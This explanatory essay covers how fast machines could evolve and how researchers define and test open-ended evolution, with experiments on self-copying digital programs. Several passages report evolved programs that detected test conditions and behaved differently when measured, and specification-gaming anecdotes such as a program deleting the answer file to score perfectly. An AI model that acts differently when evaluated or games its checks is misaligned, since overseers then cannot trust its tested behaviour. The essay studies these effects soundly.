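Search can also lengthen a generation. Suppose learning takes one day and testing each variant takes another. With four variants, tested one after another, a generation lasts five days, and the rate of 5.55 per generation becomes 1.11 per day. Learning without search achieves 1.39 per day. Testing a single variant is fastest, at 1.69 per day.

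Testing the variants at the same time avoids most of the delay but doesn't reduce the resources needed. Lo and Zhao show that an agent trying to minimize its total use of resources should search less when problems are harder or tests take more resources. If a round of learning closes a tenth of the gap and each variant takes a twentieth of the resources of a round, the agent should make nine variants on the easiest problems, but only three when a variant can close at most a fifth of the gap.

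For large AI models, both problems are serious. If a developer needs three months to train each model, the model's weights go through four generations in a year, or a hundred in one human generation. But if the developer can afford to train only two or three candidates each time, there is little variation for selection to act on. The same developer could revise an agent's prompt dozens of times in a day. An AI system's weights and prompt may therefore evolve at very different rates.

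Small improvements also take many tests to detect. Suppose one version of an agent succeeds at 50 percent of its tasks and another at 51 percent. Each version needs about 20,000 independent tests before the expected difference is twice its standard error, a common threshold for distinguishing a real difference from chance. If a test takes ten minutes, testing one version takes 139 days on one computer. A thousand computers could do it in less than four hours, using the same total computing time.

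Some results are easier to check than others. Lo and Zhao mention OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that about 10,000 AI agents had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem about the equations for the motion of fluids. According to OpenAI, the agents reached it in about 88 hours, then spent another 17 hours translating the proof into a computer-verifiable form and verifying it. No comparable check can establish that a new model will give sound medical advice or remain safe after a year of use. More computers can run more tests at once, but observing a model over a year of use still takes a year.

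Finally, a new variant has to be an improvement. In Lo and Zhao's model, every variant moves at least slightly in the right direction, which makes search look more reliable than it may be in practice. If only one variant in ten did so, a generation of four variants would contain no improvement about two-thirds of the time. An intelligent designer can improve these odds, but it's hard to say by how much without testing the designs.

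### Human culture as the comparison

Humans could keep up with machines even if machines evolve much faster than human genes. Some bacteria divide every twenty minutes in ideal conditions, which gives them more than 600,000 generations for each human one, yet they have not superseded us. Humans respond to them with vaccines, drugs and clean water, none of which requires human genes to change first.

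Even so, a fast-evolving opponent can remain a serious problem for a species that learns much faster than its genes change. Bacteria quickly evolve resistance to antibiotics, and, as Boudry mentions in his article for Quillette, smallpox is the only infectious human disease that people have eradicated.

Farmer and Belin describe human culture as essentially Lamarckian, because people pass on what they have learned and improve their tools by conscious design. They point out that culture enabled people to reach the moon in perhaps 50,000 years, while biological evolution moved much more slowly. Cultures also take working components from one another, as when a country builds its first railway with foreign locomotives. Inherited learning, design and transfer therefore give machines an advantage over human genes, but human culture has them too.

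Machines have a large advantage in copying. A surgeon needs years to teach a student, who still won't know everything the surgeon knows, whereas a copy of an AI model has all the original's abilities as soon as the file is copied. Farmer and Belin also argue that cultural change has limits without biological change, because the human brain can absorb only so much of the information that culture produces. We already rely on computers to store and process the rest.

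It is hard to treat humans and machines as separate competitors, because AI research is part of human culture and people can use AI to defend computer networks, design drugs or study other AI systems. As long as the machines do what people want, humans can also use much of their speed. Hawking's comparison omits this because it includes only slow biological evolution on the human side.

### How much AI research machines do

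Farmer and Belin say that cars "evolve" as people change their blueprints, and they expected more intelligent machines to take over more of this work. Some of that has happened in AI. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its AI model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February.

The increase is striking, but the figure needs some caution. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and "led" refers to work that Claude did under human supervision. The figure also doesn't mean that research was 26 percent faster. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and people then did the rest at their old speed, research would take 74 percent as long, making it about 1.35 times as fast. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly, research would be ten times as fast, and its speed would depend entirely on the remaining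 human work.

Lo and Zhao's model holds the effectiveness of learning, the difficulty of the problem and the number of variants constant from one generation to the next. Recursive self-improvement could change all three, since a better AI system might learn faster and design better variants. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that this feedback could speed up adaptation beyond what their model describes.

Feedback doesn't necessarily lead to runaway growth. Suppose one improvement in AI leads to another half as large, which leads to a third half as large as the second, and so on. Together, these improvements add up to only twice the first. For the process to sustain itself, each improvement would have to lead to another at least as large. A paper by Cunningham and others, published in September 2026, found that the feedback loops in AI development were not yet self-sustaining.

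That could change, and outsiders may find it hard to tell when it does. In their reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues write that people should speculate about the timescale only with "restrained confidence", because AI development lacks transparency and could accelerate through feedback. They call for immediate regulation despite this uncertainty.

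## What open-ended evolution is and how it is tested

A population can evolve quickly and then stop, as the one with two program versions did, so whether machines would evolve without limit is a separate question from how fast they would evolve. Most research on the question of limits comes from artificial life, a field that tries to recreate features of living things in software, robots and chemicals.

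### Why there is no agreed definition

Nearly everyone takes life on Earth as the model of open-ended evolution. It has produced perhaps a trillion species of microbe alone, and most scientists see no sign that it has finished. Researchers disagree about which feature of this history a machine would have to reproduce. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) lists several definitions. One, from 1995, requires that the possible types far outnumber the individuals in any realistic population. Another, from 1999, requires that new forms keep evolving instead of stopping at some optimum. A third, from 2008, requires that complexity be able to increase indefinitely.

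A system can be open-ended under one of these definitions and not under another. There are about 3 × 10¹⁴¹ possible strings of a hundred letters, so a population of such strings easily meets the 1995 definition. The population would still meet that definition after all its members had become identical and evolution had stopped.

Leading researchers have tried to settle what open-ended evolution is by making lists. Participants at a workshop in York separated the ongoing production of adaptive novelty from the ongoing growth of complexity, and divided each further. A simpler list followed a workshop in Tokyo, and begins with "interesting new kinds of entities and interactions". In *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019) offer the Tokyo list provisionally. They report that they reached no consensus on how best to categorise the subject, and admit that "interesting"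 is vague and subjective. But they can't simply drop the word, because one model they discuss produces new entities without end, yet the entities are statistically so alike that nobody would call the result inventive.

### Adaptive novelty and growing complexity

The most widely accepted hallmark of open-ended evolution is the ongoing production of adaptive novelty. To count, a trait must be both new and helpful to its carriers. This excludes most mutations, which don't help their carriers, and useful traits that spread long ago.

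Defining open-endedness by complexity allows more mathematical precision. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, write $M_t$ for the state of a system at time $t$ and $C$ for a measure of complexity. The system is open-ended if

$$\text{for every time } t \text{ there is a later time } t' \text{ with } C(M_{t'}) > C(M_t)$$

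Complexity may fall in the meantime, as long as the system always goes on to exceed any level it has reached.

Even a program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on passes this test. A common measure of a number's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. For any given length, only finitely many numbers have a shorter program, so a program that keeps counting must eventually print numbers above any level of complexity.

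Hernández-Orozco and his co-authors therefore propose a stronger definition, which also requires any drops in complexity to grow more slowly than complexity itself. Counting doesn't meet this definition, because numbers with very short descriptions, such as a million or a billion, keep turning up among numbers that have no short description.

### New values, new designs and new concepts

Another approach distinguishes kinds of novelty by how much an observer would have to change a description of the system. Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues separate a model, which describes a particular system, from a meta-model, which contains the concepts used to build models. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, adopts their three kinds of novelty under new names. His examples include simulated creatures that evolve ways of moving:

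| Taylor's term | Banzhaf's term | What the observer must change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Variation | Nothing | Limbs of a new length |
| Expansive | Innovation | The model, using existing concepts | Walking on legs, where creatures had only slithered |
| Transformational | Emergence | The concepts | Flight, where creatures had only moved on the ground |

Banzhaf and colleagues judge novelty against the current description. Once an observer has added flight to the list of concepts, a second, independent origin of flight no longer counts as transformational. Taylor judges against the description that applied at the start, so the second origin still counts. Taylor also regards endless exploratory novelty as open-endedness, because the space of possibilities may be too large for evolution to explore within the lifetime of the universe. Banzhaf's group doesn't, because that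 space is fixed.

On either view, the classification depends on the description the observer starts with. An observer who had already included height above the ground among the ways creatures could move might classify flight as merely expansive.

### Novel and learnable to an observer

In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind define open-endedness relative to an observer who tries to predict what a system produces. The system is open-ended if its output is both novel and learnable to that observer. Output is novel if, no matter when the observer stops learning, later items eventually become harder to predict. It is learnable if studying more of the earlier output makes later items easier to predict.

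A clock that strikes every hour is learnable, but it soon stops being novel. A stream of random digits is not learnable, because studying it doesn't help anyone guess the next digit. A growing body of mathematics could be both novel and learnable, since today's theorems would baffle someone who stopped reading in 1900 but would be less baffling to someone who kept reading.

The definition makes open-endedness measurable once an observer is chosen, but different observers can disagree. A series of increasingly original essays, if well encrypted, looks like noise to someone without the key. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether all reasonable observers would judge the same systems to be open-ended. They suggest using people or language models to judge novelty and learnability. This would be practical, but the result would depend on what those judges can understand. The definition doesn't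 mention reproduction, so a single inventor could count as open-ended without any evolution.

### Counting how long variants last

The best-known tests don't need a judge. In the 1990s Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed "evolutionary activity statistics", based on the idea that a variant which lasts a long time is probably useful. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, give a simple version:

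1. Choose what to count as a component, such as a gene, a whole genotype or a family of species.
2. Give each component a counter, and add one for every time step in which the component exists. The counter is its activity, $a_i(t)$.
3. Count the components present at time $t$. This number is the diversity, $D(t)$.
4. Add up the activities of those components and divide by the diversity. This gives the mean activity, $\bar A_{\text{cum}}(t)$.
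5. Add up only the activities that lie in a narrow range, from $a_0$ to $a_1$, and divide by the diversity. This gives the new activity, $A_{\text{new}}(t)$.

The range in step 5 should capture components that have only just lasted long enough to look useful. To find it, the researchers run a neutral shadow, a copy of the experiment without selection. Whenever an individual is born in the real run, a randomly chosen individual reproduces in the shadow, and whenever one dies in the real run, a randomly chosen individual dies in the shadow. The mutation rate is the same in both. A component that lasts longer in the real run than components do in the shadow has probably not lasted by chance alone.

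Here is an invented record of seven versions of a program (J to N, S and T) over six months. In the shadow run, no version lasts more than two months, so a version counts towards new activity in the month when its age reaches three months.

| Month | Versions present (age in months) | Diversity | Total activity | Mean activity | New activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | J (1), K (1) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
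| 2 | J (2), K (2), L (1) | 3 | 5 | 1.67 | 0 |
| 3 | J (3), L (2), M (1) | 3 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | J (4), L (3), N (1) | 3 | 8 | 2.67 | 1 |
| 5 | J (5), L (4), N (2), S (1) | 4 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| 6 | J (6), L (5), N (3), T (1) | 4 | 15 | 3.75 | 0.75 |

In the sixth month, for example, N is the only version that has just reached the age of three, so new activity is 3 divided by 4, the number of versions present. J, L and N have lasted longer than anything in the shadow. K, M and S did no better than chance, and it is too early to judge T.

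Bedau and colleagues classified systems by the long-term behaviour of these numbers. Others later added classes, which Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, in *The MODES Toolbox*, merge into one scheme:

| Class | New activity | Diversity | Activity per component | Type of evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Zero | Bounded | Zero | None |
| 2 | Zero | Bounded | Unbounded | Uncreative |
| 3 | Positive | Bounded | Bounded | Bounded |
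| 4a | Positive | Unbounded | Bounded | Unbounded |
| 4b | Positive | Bounded | Unbounded | Unbounded |
| 4c | Positive | Unbounded | Unbounded | Unbounded |

The original scheme had only what are now classes 1, 3 and 4a. Bedau and colleagues put the fossil record in the unbounded class and reported that Echo, a well-known artificial ecology, did not reach it. The two were not tested in quite the same way, because nobody can run a shadow of the history of life. For the fossil record, Bedau and colleagues instead assumed that any family of species successful enough to leave fossils was well adapted.

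### How the statistics mislead

A version can produce a high score just by surviving. Suppose that T disappears from the invented record after the sixth month, nothing new arrives, and J, L and N stay. A hundred months later, mean activity has risen from 3.75 to about 105, although evolution has stopped. New activity would be zero, which puts the system in class 2, but the problem is harder to spot when a few new versions keep arriving. Alastair Channon, who works on artificial life, suggested using the median instead of the mean, so that a single survivor can't drive up the score. Dolson and colleagues consider this a drastic improvement but point out that it still fails if more than half of the components are unchanging survivors.

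The statistics can also indicate adaptation where none is possible. In *The Road to Everywhere*, Miconi (2007) tested them on two populations of 100 individuals, replacing ten individuals in every generation. In one population, half the individuals at any time belonged to a randomly chosen group whose members were five times as likely as the rest to be picked to survive and reproduce. In the other, each newborn received a random fitness that had nothing to do with its genes. Offspring could not inherit an advantage in either population, so neither population could adapt by natural selection. Yet both showed high activity, and their longest-lived genotypes lasted about ten times as long as those in the shadow.

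The shadow didn't expose the error because it removes only ordinary chance. An individual with lasting good luck survives long and fills the population with relatives, which looks like the effect of a useful gene. Miconi proposes checking whether successful parents have successful children. His measure correlates the number of grandchildren a parent has with the number its child has, leaving out the grandchildren the parent has through that child. If the correlation persists, parents are passing on something that affects fitness.

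The test can also err in the opposite direction. If every child differs from its parent by at least one mutation, each complete genotype disappears when its first carrier dies. Activity then stays near zero however well the population adapts. Tracking individual genes would avoid this, but Bedau and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of component can change how a system is classified. The same system may belong to one class when they count genes and to another when they count bodies or behaviours.

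Even the choice of units can change the result. In *Flow-Lenia* (2025), whose simulated creatures are moving patterns of matter, some versions of the world scored higher than others on activity, but dividing each score by the total mass in that world reversed the order.

A system can also pass the test without being very impressive. Maley, in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, built a series of toy models until one achieved unbounded activity, and concluded from its "underwhelming success" that there must be more to open-ended evolution. Perhaps the most basic difficulty is that researchers must choose in advance which components to count. If evolution produces a kind of thing that nobody thought to count, which Taylor calls transformational novelty, the counters will not record it. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (López-Díaz,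 Rivera Torres and colleagues, 2025) adds that an old component can acquire a new function without affecting its count.

### The MODES toolbox

Dolson and colleagues designed MODES partly to avoid these problems. They measure several hallmarks of open-ended evolution separately instead of sorting systems into open-ended and not open-ended, which they consider unproductive. An experimenter can then see which hallmarks improve when a setting changes.

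MODES also replaces the shadow run, which is hard to build because the programmer has to find every point at which selection acts. It looks back from a later date and keeps only individuals that still have living descendants after a set number of generations. Where possible, it then strips each genome down to the parts that affect fitness, so that useless mutations don't count as new. It calculates four quantities from what remains:

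- Change is the number of components that were absent at the previous measurement.
- Novelty is the number that have never appeared before in the run.
- Complexity is the number of fitness-affecting parts in the most complex component.
- Ecology is the diversity of the components, taking into account how common each one is.

If the surviving types are X and Y at one measurement, X and Z at the next, and X and Y again at the third, change is 1 both times. Novelty is 1 when Z appears but 0 when Y returns. A population that keeps cycling among the same types therefore keeps scoring on change but not on novelty. The ecology score uses Shannon entropy, a standard measure of diversity. Two equally common types score 1 bit, but if one makes up 99 percent of the population, the score falls to about 0.08 bits.

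Dolson and colleagues tried the measures on a simple mathematical landscape and on Avida, a widely used system of digital organisms, and got the results they expected. This is a reasonable check, but it doesn't show that the four quantities capture everything that matters. MODES has no measure of transitions in individuality, such as the merger of microbes that produced complex cells. López-Díaz and colleagues also object that some of the measures make sense only in Avida.

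Their own alternative, Ω, applies to any system with a fixed list of possible states. It is high when a system keeps moving between different repeating patterns and stays in each for a while. It is zero if the system settles into a single pattern or produces endless novelty in which no pattern recurs. They present it as a sign of one aspect of open-endedness, not a full test. *Directing Open-Ended Evolution in Artificial Life via Multi-Scale Path Divergence* (2026) offers a newer measure, an explicit formula based on how a system's path differs over short and long periods, to replace uninterpretable scores from neural networks.

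### What open-endedness might require

Lewontin's conditions are enough to get selection started but not to keep it inventive, so researchers have looked for further requirements. L. B. Soros and Kenneth Stanley used an artificial world called Chromaria, whose inhabitants are patterned, coloured circles. Soros tested three conditions there:

- An individual must meet some minimum standard before it can reproduce. Otherwise, creatures that do nothing but copy themselves could fill the world. In Chromaria, a circle must find a place that matches its own colours.
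- New types of individual must create new ways of meeting the standard. This prevents evolution from running out of opportunities. A circle that settles in Chromaria becomes part of the scenery, and later circles can match it.
- Individuals must decide for themselves how they interact with the world. If the programmer decides, evolution can't invent new ways of interacting.

Dolson and colleagues report that Soros removed the conditions in control experiments and found strong evidence that Chromaria needs all three for continuing change and novelty. Most proposed requirements have weaker support. But the evidence comes from one artificial world and doesn't establish that the three conditions together are sufficient.

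Miconi sets out conditions for the most complex organisms to become steadily more complex. Useful designs of unlimited complexity must be possible, and the search method must not limit complexity. Complex organisms must also be robust enough to survive what evolves next. Finally, from any point, evolution must have more ways to reach successful designs of equal or greater complexity than to reach designs that wipe out their ancestors. This guards against a simple, fast-breeding organism that overruns everything else. Without this last condition, natural selection can prevent complexity from growing at all, whereas a random search would still find complex designs eventually.

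Taylor argues that much of the theory of open-endedness explains only exploratory novelty. Organisms can keep exploring if, for instance, they change one another's environment, so that what counts as fit keeps changing. New kinds of ability depend more on what organisms are made of and on the laws of their world. That world should have several domains of behaviour, such as movement, chemistry and light, so that evolution isn't confined to one. It should also have bridges between domains, such as a pigment that turns light into a chemical signal. Combinations of parts should have properties that the parts lack, or larger organisms will only have more of the same abilities. Even with an ideal mutation rate and copying rule, organisms in a simulated world may be unable to evolve sight if the world's laws don't allow it.

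### What the undecidability theorem proves

A problem is undecidable if no program can solve every case. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues proved a link between undecidability and their stronger definition of open-ended evolution.

Their theorem concerns systems in which a program could calculate every state from the starting conditions. They call such a system adapted at a given time if its state contains nearly all the information needed to describe its environment. The environment may change, so the system may have to adapt repeatedly. By the theorem, if the system also has strong open-ended evolution, no program can calculate all the times at which it is adapted, though one might find a limited number of them.

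The proof uses measures of complexity that give low scores to both very regular and random objects. One of them, sophistication, splits the description of an object into a program that captures its structure and an input that supplies the random details, and counts only the program. Suppose a program could calculate the time of the system's $i$-th adaptation from $i$. Combined with the system's rules, it would also produce the adapted state at that time. When $i$ is a random-looking number, the fixed program supplies all the structure and $i$ supplies only details, so the sophistication of the state stays low. There are infinitely many such numbers, so complexity would keep falling back to a level that grows at most like $\log \log i$, which is only about 5 when $i$ is a billion (using base 2). The stronger definition rules out such drops, so the assumed program can't exist.

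Undecidability is necessary for strong open-endedness here but not sufficient, since many undecidable systems do nothing that resembles evolution. The proof covers three measures of complexity. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture that it extends to all suitable measures, but mention a known algorithm that may be a counterexample. A different definition of open-endedness, such as one based on adaptive novelty alone, would need a different proof. Their one example of a system with strong open-ended evolution is not computable, because running it would require solving the halting problem. They also don't prove that machines can't be creative, which some theorists argue on other grounds.

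### Finite time and memory

The theorem also assumes an unlimited number of possible states, which no real computer has. A deterministic program with a fixed amount of memory and no outside input must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on, so it can't evolve forever in the strict sense.

This limit hardly matters in practice, because even 300 bits of memory have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, far more than any computer could visit. Banzhaf and colleagues therefore distinguish theoretical open-endedness, which requires endless novelty, from effective open-endedness, which requires only sufficient novelty.

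A more serious problem is that every test runs for a finite time. One system might produce a useful new form every ten generations forever, while another has only 100 possible forms and finds a thousandth of the remaining ones in each generation. After 100 generations, the first would have produced 10 forms and the second about 9.5, so an experimenter could not tell them apart. After 10,000 generations, the first would have produced 1,000 and the second would have stopped at 100. "Unbounded" in the activity classes can therefore only mean that a number was still rising when the run ended. The same is true of life on Earth, although its record is much longer.

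Some researchers test for limits on evolution by enlarging the simulated world. If evolution levels off in a small world but goes further whenever the computer has more room, the limit came from the computer. Packard and colleagues say this property, called indefinite scalability, has become a hallmark of open-ended systems. They report that Channon found evidence of it in Geb, an artificial world of evolving neural networks, when he increased both the size of the world and the maximum size of the networks. But the complexity of the most complex individuals grew only with the logarithm of these limits. On that trend, each tenfold increase in the limits adds the same amount of complexity.

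## What self-copying programs have evolved

Researchers can rerun an artificial world as often as they like, which is impossible with the history of life. The most direct experiments use digital organisms. Unlike the candidates in an evolutionary algorithm, these programs copy themselves, so a mutation can make one sterile or change how it reproduces.

### Tierra and its parasites

The ecologist Thomas Ray described the first successful experiments of this kind in a 1991 paper, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*. His artificial world, Tierra, was a block of computer memory in which programs took turns running. Ray wrote the first program, the ancestor, by hand. It used 80 instructions to measure its own length, reserve a space of that size, copy itself there one instruction at a time and start the copy running.

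Tierra had no fitness function. Its memory occasionally changed at random, and programs sometimes copied themselves incorrectly. When the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper removed programs from the front of a queue. New programs joined at the back, and programs that caused errors moved forward, so the reaper usually removed old and faulty programs first.

Shorter programs took less time to copy, so selection favoured them. One type had only 45 instructions, because it had lost the part that does the copying. It reproduced by running a neighbour's copying instructions. Tierra allowed programs to run each other's instructions, but not to write over each other's space. Ray called these programs parasites. They couldn't reproduce without hosts nearby, so they became rarer when they had displaced too many hosts. Some hosts then evolved resistance, and others evolved a way to capture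 a parasite's processor time and copy themselves with it. Ray had not programmed any of these behaviours. Programs that could copy themselves without help eventually shrank to as few as 22 instructions.

Parasites could exist only because hosts did, so for a while evolution in Tierra created its own opportunities, as Soros's experiments in Chromaria suggest it must. But new forms eventually stopped appearing. Russell Standish later measured the complexity of Tierra's programs and found no growth. Bedau and others applied their activity statistics to Evita, a similar system, and found no sign of unbounded evolution either. The Evita result is weaker evidence because Evita had no parasites, and parasites caused much of Tierra's variety.

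Pressure to copy quickly may partly explain why evolution in Tierra stalled. Each extra instruction delayed a program's next copy, and programs had few ways to make up the lost time.

### Avida's rewards for simpler functions

Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created in 1993, gives programs extra processor time for performing computations. A long program can therefore reproduce faster than a short one. If it is twice as long but runs four times as fast, it copies itself in half the time.

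In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used these rewards to study how a complex ability could evolve. They started with a program that could copy itself but could not perform any logic functions. The hardest function they rewarded, EQU, compares two numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they agree. For 1100 and 1010, the answer is 1001. The programs' only logic instruction was NAND, and EQU requires at least five NAND operations in the right arrangement.

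EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when the researchers also rewarded eight simpler functions, and in none of 50 when they rewarded only EQU. This difference is far too large to be luck. Zero out of 50 doesn't prove that EQU was unreachable without the other rewards, though, since a success rate of 5 percent would produce that result about one time in thirteen.

No particular simpler function was essential, so populations could evolve EQU in different ways. The first programs to perform complex functions differed from their parents by only one or two mutations, but those mutations worked only because of many earlier ones, some of which had been harmful when they first appeared.

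Avida's programs have also evolved abilities that helped their fitness only indirectly. Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2013), in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution*, put digital organisms in environments where good decisions required information about past experience, and one population evolved a way to count steps.

In the EQU experiment, however, the researchers chose which nine functions to reward. A program that performed all nine could still become faster or more reliable, but it would not be rewarded for any further function. The experiment shows how evolution can reach a difficult function when easier ones are rewarded along the way, but it doesn't show where an endless supply of such functions would come from.

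### Meeting the criterion in an unintended way

Rewards and tests can also produce results the experimenter did not want. Ofria once tried to prevent Avida's programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the computer measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because programs evolved that recognised the inputs of the test environment and did not copy themselves there. Ofria then gave the test the same kind of random inputs as the main environment. Programs evolved that performed their speed-boosting computations only some of the time, which gave them a fair chance of passing.

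This is one of 32 anecdotes that Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, selected from 90 submissions by researchers in the field. In several others, the fitness function didn't measure what the programmer had in mind:

- Karl Sims scored simulated creatures by their speed, hoping that they would learn to walk. Some evolved into tall, rigid towers that picked up speed by falling over.
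- A system for repairing software scored programs by comparing their output with a file of correct answers. One program deleted the file, produced no output and got a perfect score.
- In a tournament of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board, one program won by playing moves extremely far away. Its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent the board, and crashed.

Lehman and colleagues also include cases in which evolution found better solutions than the experimenter had thought possible, or reinvented something found in nature. They chose anecdotes that were striking, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often such results occur.

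Ofria's case is a small example of the breeder scenario. He controlled which programs survived and tested every mutant, but still got the result he was trying to prevent. His test removed the mutants that were fast while he was measuring them and left the ones that were fast only afterwards, so programs could pass it without any intention to deceive him. This supports the worry of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry about judging AI systems by their behaviour.

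### Copying that arises from random code

Ray and Lenski both began with a program that could already copy itself. Others have asked whether copying can arise from random code. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that John Koza found self-replicating Lisp programs by random search.

In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a "primordial soup" with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. They used BFF, a simple programming language in which only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. The computer never scores the programs. In each round, or epoch, it joins random pairs end to end, runs each pair as one program and cuts it in two again. Since the programs can write over themselves and each other, one half may come out as a copy of the other.

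In 40 percent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 epochs. The researchers varied the conditions to find out why:

| Starting soup | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with mutation | 16,000 | 40% |
| Random, with no mutation and a fixed sequence of pairings | 16,000 | About 50% |
| Random, with mutation | 128 | 0.3% |
| Random, plus one handwritten self-copier | 128 | 22% |

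A copier present from the start should have taken over within 128 epochs in at least some runs. Since this almost never happened, most copiers must have arisen later. Takeovers also happened without mutation. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that copiers arise mainly because programs modify themselves and each other.

Two members of the same team have since qualified this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that spots a self-copier before it spreads. In a variant of the same language, a soup of interacting programs produced its first copier after about 5 million programs on average, while drawing completely random programs took 29 million. But random drawing needed only 450,000 when the researchers made half of the bytes instructions, and 94,000 when they also treated one more helpful byte value as an instruction.

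So interaction is not an especially good way to find the first copier if someone knows which bytes to favour. Without that knowledge, the soup did better than random drawing, partly because its programs came to write more useful bytes. A takeover still requires interaction, because a copier can spread only by writing over other programs.

Copiers appeared much more readily in some languages than in others. In one version of the language Forth, where a single byte can copy itself, copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, no copier appeared even after billions of executions. The shortest copier the researchers could write was 60 bytes long in SUBLEQ and 25 bytes in a modified version. A particular four-byte sequence turns up by chance about once in 4.3 billion tries, and a particular 25-byte sequence about once in 10⁶⁰. The odds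 of getting a copier are better than this, since more than one sequence would work. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues think length is critical but probably not the only factor.

### Copying and calculating in 32 bytes

In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) gave self-copying programs a task besides copying themselves. They used 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each, written in the machine code of the Z80, a microprocessor from the 1970s. They divided the programs among 32 niches and gave each niche a polynomial to calculate, such as 2n or n³ + n² + n.

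When the computer selects a program for testing, it checks whether the program calculates its polynomial correctly for three inputs. A program that fails has a 30 percent chance of interacting with another program, and one that passes is much more likely to interact. Solving the task doesn't copy the program, so a self-copying program will eventually write over a good calculator that can't reproduce. One interaction in twenty draws the partner from the whole population, which lets programs move between niches.

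Copying and calculating evolved together from random bytes. Cicala and colleagues report that this happened consistently over a million epochs, though they give no percentage for copying alone. Their figures for the tasks come from 2,000 runs, and from another 2,000 in which the computer did the copying:

| Polynomials | Solved with evolved copying | Solved with built-in copying |
|---|---|---|
| 18 linear | In most runs | In most runs |
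| 10 quadratic | In about 50–60% of runs | In over 96% of runs |
| 4 cubic | In 4–7% of runs | In 21–31% of runs |

Having to evolve reproduction made the programs worse at the harder tasks, because the copying code took up space and sometimes failed. But it also led to more varied routes to the same solutions.

The tasks also changed how programs reproduced. The earliest successful copiers used sixteen pairs of instructions, with each pair copying two bytes. These instructions filled all 32 bytes of the program, so the number of solved tasks fell as the copiers spread. Programs built around a block-copy instruction later replaced them. These programs need as few as four bytes for copying, and mutations are less likely to break them. The replacement also happened without tasks, but more slowly. When the researchers disabled the block-copy instruction, a more complicated copying loop evolved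 and took over, but without tasks this takeover was still incomplete after ten million epochs.

Programs penalised for long calculations evolved to halt as soon as they had an answer. In a minority of runs, they halted only during the test. The test usually put a nonzero number in one part of the processor, while interactions always began with zero there, and programs evolved to behave differently in the two cases. Ofria's programs had evolved to detect tests in much the same way.

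The fourth finding is that the populations solved only linear polynomials when niches exchanged no programs. They solved significantly more tasks at an exchange rate of 5 percent than at either zero or 50 percent. The researchers also gave entire populations, each 32 times as large as a niche, a single task. Such populations solved at most 15 of the simplest tasks, even when nearly correct answers earned partial credit. As in the EQU experiment, solutions to easy problems helped evolution reach hard ones, but here programs carried those solutions from one niche to another.

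### Diversity without a set goal

All of these programs run one instruction after another. Flow-Lenia, the world of moving patterns mentioned earlier, is instead a continuous cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell changes according to the cells around it. The cells contain matter, which can move but never appears or disappears. Each bit of matter carries its own rule for how to move. When streams with different rules meet, the rules compete to govern that spot. Random mutations also alter the rules. A rule succeeds if it comes to govern more matter.

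In *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025), Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues searched for settings that make such worlds behave differently from one another. Their algorithm repeatedly picks a target combination of measurements, such as how compressible the world is and how much the proportions of its rules change. It then alters the settings of an earlier world that came close to the target and runs the result. This covered significantly more of the range of possible measurements than random settings did. Some worlds contained patterns that resembled feeding, colonies and the splitting of one species into two.

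The algorithm kept finding new kinds of world, but evolution inside any one of them may not have kept producing new forms. One of the measurements adds up the squares of all increases in a rule's share of the matter. Two rules that took turns rising from 40 to 60 percent would raise this score forever without anything new appearing.

### Why most systems level off

Michel and colleagues note that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity. Researchers have proposed several explanations and tested some better than others.

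One explanation is that the worlds are too small. Cicala's soup held about half a million programs, whereas the Earth has something like 10³⁰ microbes, each with a far longer genome. Channon's enlargements of Geb support this explanation, though with diminishing returns. Michel and colleagues reran some of their worlds at six sizes and found organised structures larger than a whole world of the original size. But the enormous single-task populations of Cicala and colleagues show that size isn't enough by itself.

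Better evidence supports the idea that evolution stops when it runs out of new niches. Removing the simpler rewards kept EQU from evolving, and cutting the links between niches kept quadratic solutions from evolving. Soros's experiments in Chromaria also support the idea. But in the first two cases, the researchers supplied the niches. Tierra's parasites and hosts created their own niches and still stopped producing new ones.

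The laws of an artificial world may also limit what can evolve there. The failures in SUBLEQ and the slower takeover without the block-copy instruction show that a world's basic instructions affect which copiers evolve and how fast. Neither experiment tests Taylor's broader claim that new kinds of ability depend on a world's laws.

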